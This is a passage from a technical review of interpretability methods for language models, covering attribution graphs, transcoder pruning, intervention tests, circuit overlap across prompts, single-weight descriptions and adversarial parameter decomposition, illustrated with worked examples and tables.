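For example, a graph might have three nodes: a token, a feature and a logit. The token contributes 4 to the feature and −1 directly to the logit, and the feature contributes 3 to the logit. The token is the feature's only input, so its share of the feature is 1. The edges into the logit have absolute values of 3 and 1, so the feature's share of the logit is 0.75 and the token's direct share is 0.25.

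| Target | Matrix | From the token | From the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | A | 1 | 0 |
| Logit | A | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Logit | A² | 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 | 0 |
| Logit | B | 1 | 0.75 |

The token has an influence of 1 on the logit because everything in this graph comes from it, and the feature has an influence of 0.75. Taking absolute values discards the sign of each contribution. The token raises the logit by 3 through the feature and lowers it by 1 directly, but both paths are positive in B. Two large contributions that cancel each other would therefore both look important.

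We can use the same matrix to measure how much of an explanation is missing. Suppose only 3 of the 4 units into the feature come from the token, and the other comes from an error term. The error's influence on the logit is then 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, and the token's falls to about 0.81. The replacement score is the share of the influence that starts at tokens rather than errors, here about 0.81. The completeness score also counts inputs from features. It is the average share of a node's inputs that come from tokens or features, with more weight on influential nodes.

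To prune the graph, the researchers rank the nodes by their influence on the logits and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keep the top edges that account for 98% of the total score. The graph can have millions of edges before pruning, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges.

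Ameisen and colleagues show how different pruning cutoffs affect the attribution graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". They count pruned nodes as errors.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes lowers completeness by 0.04, and removing the last 28 lowers it by 0.12. There is no obvious place to stop. The researchers say they chose their default by hand to keep graphs readable, so the size of a published graph depends partly on how much readers can take in.

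### Where the sparsity comes from

The graph is small because most features are inactive on the prompt and the researcher then deletes most of what is left. The procedure does not train the edges to be sparse, since transcoder training penalizes only the feature activations.

This is still true of recent transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows exactly 360 active features per token across the 36 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These are selected from all layers together, so layer 16 gets about 14 and the last layer fewer than one on average. Compared with a fixed number per layer, this slightly improved reconstruction and gave graphs with higher replacement and completeness scores. But the method controls only the number of nodes.

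Sparsity from training the transcoder trades off against sparsity from pruning the graph. In a review by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained GPT-2 transcoders with different numbers of active features, then pruned the graphs by different amounts. For a given final size, the best graphs came from transcoders with roughly 5 to 10 times as many active features as remained after pruning. Training directly for the final sparsity gave worse graphs, as did starting with far more features and pruning heavily.

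Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs from MLP neurons, so sparse features aren't strictly necessary either. When a graph includes all the neurons, the replacement score is 1 because nothing is approximated. At 10 to 100 active units, one published family of transcoders scored higher than an equally sparse set of neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not.

A few methods train for something closer to sparse edges. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to make its attention patterns sparse. An edge between two positions can pass through many heads, and accounting for 90% of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in the new model. This makes each edge simpler but does not directly reduce the number of edges.

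No published method seems to penalize the edges of a whole attribution graph, but two come close. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers have trained SAEs with a penalized mask so that only a few pairs of features determine where a head attends. Jacobian SAEs penalize the derivative across an MLP, and the attribution across the MLP is that derivative times the source's activation.

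### Completing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their graphs with a made-up name, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right place, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These activate "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which raise the logit of "DAG". Features that represent being inside an acronym also raise it.

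Each of these labels stands for a supernode, a group of features that the researchers put together by hand. For example, three features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Here it only matters that the word starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked in general.

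The researchers tested the graph by setting the activations of one supernode at a time to the negative of their original values. Suppressing a word's features reduced the activation of the features for its first letter. The activation of the "say DA_" features fell when the researchers suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts.

Suppressing "say _A" in this way hardly changed the output. That supernode has one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and affects the logit only through "say DA_". Setting the feature to −5 times its original value did change the output. But such a large intervention puts the model in a state it would rarely reach by itself, so the result is weaker evidence about the original computation.

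The word "National" has very little influence in the graph, even though the model must match it to the "N" in the prompt to produce the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph treats as fixed.

### Adding 36 and 59

The second case is the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its graph shows the same stages as the virtual weights between addition features. On the last-digit path, the lookup feature for 6 + 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Parallel paths track the size of the numbers at different levels of precision, and one of them leads to a feature for sums near 92. Together, these two features give the answer, 95.

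If these paths are really separate, disturbing one should leave the others mostly intact. Ameisen and colleagues again flipped the activations of one supernode at a time:

| Suppressed features | Effect |
|---|---|
| A number's last digit | The whole last-digit path weakens, but "near 92" barely changes |
| A number's approximate size | The size path weakens, but the last-digit path barely changes |
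| The lookup for 6 + 9 | The model's answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sums ending in 95 | The answers spread over a wider range |

The separation in the first two rows is strong evidence for the graph. A general disruption of the model would have damaged both paths.

The exact answers are harder to explain. With the "ends in 6" feature suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the right tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The graph therefore predicts which part of the answer will change but not what it will change to.

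Unlike the virtual weights, the graph for 36 + 59 also shows how much each connection contributed to this answer, including through attention.

### Testing the graph against the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so only interventions on the original model can confirm that the graph also describes the original. Some interventions, however, are almost certain to agree with the graph. The researchers change a feature's activation, calculate the resulting MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, and hold those outputs and the attention patterns fixed while the rest of the model runs. The direct effect on a later feature up to that layer is then the same product of decoder and encoder vectors that they used to calculate the edge.

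If the graph has a path from feature A to B to C, suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, so the informative results are the effects on C and on the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a range of behaviors in Claude 3.5 Haiku and treated changes in the output as the most important evidence. They labeled and grouped the features before running any interventions, so the results could not influence the labels.

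Ameisen and colleagues tested the edges more systematically on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph, measured how much the later features changed, and compared these changes with the influence matrix. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that influence ranks the effects perfectly. Influence also predicted an ablation's effect on the output better than direct edges to the logits did, which supports counting indirect paths.

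This is good evidence that the graphs pick out the connections that matter most. But the test compares absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a feature moved in the predicted direction. Each ablation also covered the feature's own layer and the next two, where some of the agreement is probably automatic.

A harder test is whether the two models respond in the same way to the same change. Ameisen and colleagues applied identical changes to the 18-layer model and its local replacement and compared the responses layer by layer. One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The errors compounded in later layers, where the direction of the replacement's response became gradually less accurate and its size could be badly wrong.

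Larger transcoders did worse on size, even though they reconstruct the activations better. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization factors are the cause. In the real model, a larger residual stream is rescaled more strongly, which dampens a disturbance. The local model lacks this damping because its normalization factors are fixed.

The cross-layer design can create another mismatch between the graph and the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them with features in layer 1 that write to all the later layers, which makes the graph easier to read. But in the layer-by-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then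 reinforce each other. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of its computation.

### Failures on the prompt itself

An attribution graph can leave out what a reader most wants to know, even about the prompt it describes. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to the "Sally" logit, but it doesn't explain why the model copied that word. The model copied it because an attention head searches for a word that followed an earlier "Aunt", and this search takes place in the attention pattern, which the graph leaves out.

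The problem is more serious in a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B", and the graph traces this to the letter "B" in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. With further interventions, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that fire on correct answers and are crucial here, but the graph did not connect them to the output.

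Kamath and colleagues address both cases by breaking attention scores down into pairs of features, as Ge and colleagues had done. The breakdown shows, for instance, that the heads behind the answer "B" attend to "correct answer" features. To keep track of the heads, Kamath and colleagues went back to SAEs on the residual stream, so the edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may apply only to inputs very close to the prompt.

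The graph also omits suppressed features, such as the "can't answer" features that known names switch off. A researcher who suspects a particular feature can add it, but otherwise would have to search tens of millions of inactive features.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that would switch on if a single other feature were ablated. Li's remedy for TopK SAEs could help because it also covers inactive features. Li recommends it for anyone who uses a graph to learn which features an intervention would turn on or off. Researchers can also use the prompt pairs of Marks and colleagues to score a feature that is inactive on one prompt, but they have to choose a pair in which the feature is active on the other prompt.

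Error terms can hide the computation even when attention and suppression don't. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, with the spelling and capitals scrambled. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active when it began to answer. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had activated those features.

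This prompt is unlike most of the transcoder's training text, so we should expect large errors. They also occur on more ordinary text. The largest transcoder for Haiku has an average normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, with 235 active features per token. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that errors often block the important paths in other models too.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are from that quarter.

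## Moving between single prompts and claims about all inputs

Even a complete attribution graph describes only one prompt. Researchers who want to make a claim about all inputs can collect many graphs and see how much they share. They can also start from the weights, which are the same for every input, and find out when the model uses each one.

### Counting distinct edges

Suppose a researcher traces 1,000 prompts and finds 50 edges on each. The prompts may all use the same 50 edges, or no two may share any, in which case the model uses 50,000. The individual graphs are equally small in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the researcher can merge the graphs one at a time and plot the number of distinct edges against the number of prompts. Four possible curves have these values:

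| Edges on each prompt | 1 prompt | 10 prompts | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 shared, 10 drawn at random from a pool of 500 | 50 | 131 | 474 | 540 |
| 40 shared, 10 always new | 50 | 140 | 1,040 | 10,040 |
| 50 always new | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

The slope of the curve is the number of new edges that one more prompt is likely to add. Once the curve is flat, the list is nearly complete for prompts of that kind.

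The overlap between pairs of prompts does not show whether the list of edges will stop growing as prompts are added. In both middle rows, two prompts share about 40 of their 50 edges, and the totals are still close after ten prompts. After 1,000 prompts, one list is essentially complete, while the other is still growing by ten edges per prompt.

Some of the growth can come from the tracing method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examined 330 circuits found by running a circuit-finding procedure with different settings on the greater-than task in GPT2-small. Of 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 231 in at least 10% of the circuits, and seven in more than 80%. A count of edges across prompts therefore needs a control that measures how many edges appear when only the settings change.

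### What averages hide

Averaging attributions over prompts gives a shorter description but can hide important edges. An edge that contributes 5 on one prompt in 1,000 and nothing on the others averages 0.005. It ranks below an edge that contributes 0.01 on every prompt, although it may determine the answer on its one prompt. Contributions of opposite sign also cancel, as they do in an averaged Jacobian. Averaging absolute values prevents cancellation but still hides rare edges.

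*Circuit-Diff* (2026) pools a feature's scores over several phrasings of the same fact with a power mean:

pooled score = (average of score^ρ)^(1/ρ)

It reports the result for ρ = ½ and ρ = 2. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of ten phrasings, and another scores 10 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary average of 1. With ρ = ½, the first still scores 1 but the second scores only 0.1, so this version favors features that recur. With ρ = 2, the first again scores 1 but the second scores 3.2, so this version favors features with a strong effect on a single phrasing.

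The method discards features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings. This is sensible when the phrasings all concern the same fact, because a change of sign is then probably noise. On a wider range of prompts, the rule would also remove features whose effect depends on context.

Positive and negative attributions can also cancel within a single prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, builds its graph before summing each feature's attributions over all positions. If it summed them first, the graph would leave out any feature whose attributions cancel.

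### The same heads with different inputs

Ge and colleagues made an early attempt to find both local and global circuits, but they use these words differently. Their local circuits explain an intermediate feature, and their global circuits explain the model's output. They trace both on particular inputs.

In one of their examples, a fixed connection contributes very different shares of a feature's activation at different points in the text. The feature, in GPT2-small, fires inside square brackets, and its main input comes from a feature for opening brackets. On a test string with nested brackets, this input supplied about 103% of the activation inside the inner pair and 314% just after that pair closed. Shares can exceed 100% because closing brackets contribute negative amounts.

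Ge and colleagues also compared two prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names. One is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the other begins with "When John and Mary". GPT2-small predicts "Mary" for both. The circuits for the two prompts use the same attention heads but completely different features. When Mary comes second, the model relies on a feature for a name that follows "and". When Mary comes first, it relies on a feature for people or things likely to be the main topic.

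How much two circuits overlap therefore depends on the units. When the units are whole components, even circuits for unrelated tasks can look alike. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, one attribution method gave identical circuits for Boolean logic and this name task in a Gemma-2 model.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied the name task on a larger scale. Their method traces a separate circuit for each prompt and explains why each head attended where it did, which most attribution graphs leave out. A head's raw attention score between two positions, whose residual streams are x and x′, is a sum over pairs of fixed directions:

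score = σ_1 (x · u_1)(v_1 · x′) + σ_2 (x · u_2)(v_2 · x′) + …

The directions u_k and v_k and the strengths σ_k come from the head's weights. A signal is what one earlier component, such as another head, writes along one of these directions. The method ranks the signals by their effect on the attention and removes them one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges into that head, and the method repeats the process for the heads that wrote them.

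For the name task, the average circuit had 154 edges in GPT2-small and 215 in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers used prompts with both name orders and 15 wordings, and grouped the circuits by how many edges they shared. The circuits from GPT2-small formed two clear groups, one for each name order, and the wording made little difference. Those from Pythia-160M formed many smaller groups that depended on the wording. A circuit found on one prompt may therefore be a fair guide to the circuits for other prompts in its group, but the groups have to be found separately for each model.

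In GPT2-small, one late head that copies the answer receives very different signals depending on whether the answer is the first or second name. When it is the second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal automatically labeled "second item in a parallel pair". When it is the first, the signals are more general cues about sentence structure. This distinction is probably real, since Ge and colleagues found similar results with a very different method that uses SAE features.

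The labels are less trustworthy than the grouping. Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if a language model matched its label to strongly activating text more often than to random text. Only 63% of signals in GPT2-small and 31% in Gemma-2-2B met this lenient standard. The method also doesn't explain why an MLP wrote a particular signal.

Circuits found on different groups of prompts can have different edges without reflecting different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that most studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of the chosen components, including edges outside the circuit. A circuit can therefore pass the test even if its list of edges is wrong. Checking whether two groups of prompts need different edges requires running the model with only the edges in each circuit.

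### How much of a model one input needs

*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) measures how large a subgraph must be to reproduce a model's output. It covers ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and uses 5,000 Wikipedia passages of about 40 words each.

Each edge in their graphs is one of the vectors the model sums: an MLP's output, what one head moves from one position to another, or the residual stream carried forward. A 100-token input to a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer gives about 5 million edges. The method scores each edge by its size as a share of everything that arrives at the same point. It builds a subgraph from the last position in the last layer, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that connects to the subgraph so far. The researchers then set all edges outside the subgraph to zero and compared the output probabilities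 with the original ones.

About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1%, the subgraph reproduced the top 40% to 60% of the probability mass, and going beyond that took roughly ten times as many edges. In the 100-token example, 0.1% is 5,000 edges and 1% is 50,000, so even a very sparse subgraph can be far too large to read. These edge counts are upper bounds, because vector size is only a rough guide to a vector's effect and a better search might find smaller subgraphs.

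At the 0.1% level, two random inputs had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5 in the components they used, which means they shared about two-thirds of them if both used the same number. Kervadec and colleagues call this shared core highly stable. But they compared only layers and heads, and the name task shows that the same heads can carry quite different features.

Some inputs needed more of the graph than others. The amount rose slightly with the model's uncertainty about the next token (average correlation 0.22). It was lower when the most likely token was a common word, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.45. Inputs that needed more of the graph in one model also tended to need more in the others. A circuit study that uses only easy prompts with common answers may therefore underestimate how much of the model other prompts need.

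### When a single weight matters

Comparing graphs shows how much prompts have in common, but not when the model will use a particular connection. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead took one nonzero MLP weight at a time and tried to describe the text on which it matters.

They first set the weight to zero and measured how much the model's prediction changed at every token in a collection of text. They gave a language model the tokens that accounted for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side. The language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that returns true or false for a token in context.

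To score a description, the researchers compared four losses. L_full is the loss of the unchanged model, and L_zero is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. L_in is the loss when the weight is active only where the description is true, and L_out when it is active only where the description is false. The score is

recovery = 1 − (L_in − L_full) / (L_zero − L_full)

inverse = 1 − (L_out − L_full) / (L_zero − L_full)

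score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If L_in is 2.3401, the recovery is 0.9, so the description covers most of the places where the weight helps. If L_out is 2.3408, the inverse is 0.2, so the weight does little elsewhere. The score is 0.8, above the required 0.75. A description that is always true would get a perfect score, so the researchers also rejected any description true for more than half of all tokens.

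They chose the best description on one portion of the text and tested it on others. To count toward the robust rate, the strictest measure, a weight needed an average score over ten new portions that was high enough and reliably better than chance.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
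| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The sparse model's rate on the original text is less than twice the dense model's, but its robust rate is more than six times the dense model's. The descriptions of dense weights mostly fitted incidental features of the text that produced them. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

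One weight in the code model matters on the keywords "import" and "from". In the same model, a neuron that fires on numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and several of these matter for numbers of different lengths, which the single label "detects numbers" would leave out.

Most of the nonzero weights still failed, even in the sparse models. Some of these weights may have a clear role that a short function can't express. Nearly all the functions depended on only one to three neighboring tokens, and none tracked anything like whether a string was still open. Removing one weight at a time can also miss weights that back each other up, because removing either alone changes little.

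This method presents the two kinds of explanation side by side. It lists fixed weights and when each one matters, but it determines when they matter by measuring the output. It doesn't show what each weight computes or how the weights combine to produce an answer.

### Fixed components with a measure of use

Parameter decomposition aims to find better units than single weights by splitting a model's weights into fixed pieces and estimating which pieces are needed on each input. Two methods from 2025 applied this idea mainly to toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, using a new method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

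VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = U_1 V_1ᵀ + U_2 V_2ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term, called a subcomponent, reads one direction V_c and writes one direction U_c. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. Unlike a transcoder, the decomposition keeps the model's own nonlinear functions.

A second network takes the model's activations and gives every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token position. A value of 0 means that removing some or all of the subcomponent there should not change the model's output. To test this, training multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g and 1 and checks whether the output changes. Some of these numbers are random, and an adversary chooses others to change the output as much as possible. Further penalties keep the importances low and discourage subcomponents that are important on many tokens.

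The adversary prevents errors caused by cancellation, as does the safeguard that a commenter on Drori's post proposed for pruned circuits. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, a method that only tests removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once could discard both. VPD has to keep both because the adversary can remove one and leave the other.

The model used 9,972 subcomponents in total but only about 205 at each token position. The number of distinct subcomponents therefore can't keep growing with more prompts the way the number of edges does in the last row of the first table. The total also doesn't seem to depend much on how many subcomponents were available. When the researchers varied the available number from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all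 the extra features they were given.

Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the decomposition leaves out much of what the model learned later.

### Merging explanations of different prompts

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that their strict test lets researchers merge explanations. Suppose the set S_1 of subcomponents is enough to explain the output on prompt 1, and S_2 is enough on prompt 2. Any subcomponent in S_2 but not S_1 should be harmless on prompt 1, whether present or absent. The combined set should therefore work on both prompts, and adding more prompts should gradually produce a global description.

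Ordinary pruned circuits don't have this property. A circuit may work only while a canceling unit stays deleted, and merging it with a circuit that contains that unit would break it.

The researchers tried both kinds of pruning on "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Pruning without an adversary left six subcomponents and raised the probability to 0.895, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could restore parts of the removed subcomponents. Pruning against an adversary left 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could then reduce the probability only to 0.443. The smaller circuit looks much clearer, but it omits the subcomponents that suppress competing answers.

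For "The prince lost his crown", the method kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the first graph at the same positions. Merging the two graphs would give 215 subcomponents, so changing the gender of one noun added 65. Two prompts are too few to show how quickly the additions would decline as more prompts were merged.

It is also unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough to merge the sets of subcomponents from many prompts. With 20 steps to search for harmful changes, the adversary altered the output probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.83. With 160 steps, the divergence was 25.3, while setting all the weight matrices to zero gave 67.2. As with pruned circuits, complete robustness may be too much to expect. Merging is also a gentler test, because the subcomponents added from other prompts are not chosen to do damage. More encouragingly, random masks raised the loss only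 to 2.84. A direct test would merge the sets from thousands of prompts and measure the loss on each prompt.

VPD goes further than the single-weight descriptions because it uses the same pieces to reconstruct all the weights and to explain the model's behavior on each prompt. The connections between pieces are less general. Each edge in the princess graph is a local derivative times the source's activation and causal importance, so it applies only to that prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that such a graph shows where information flows but can't be used to compute the output without the original model. The network that estimates causal importance is also unexplained, so the decomposition shows when a piece is necessary but not why.

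Attention is a partial exception. A head's raw attention score breaks down into pairs of subcomponents, just as it does into pairs of features, and each pair contributes

(activation of the first) × (fixed interaction at that distance) × (activation of the second)

The fixed interactions can help explain when a subcomponent matters. For example, one subcomponent in layer 1 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". Its fixed interactions are strongest with two others, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". It usually matters in phrases like "it is" and "there are" but not in "she is", even though it responds to the verb in all three. The fixed interactions account for much of this difference, and also for a mistake in which the verb attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

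Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons. They changed the direction it writes so that the model would predict "o", which completes a surprised face. The edit worked, but brief fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with less effect on other text. They had chosen emoticons because the model has several subcomponents devoted to them, so the edit doesn't show how often a single subcomponent controls a behavior this cleanly.
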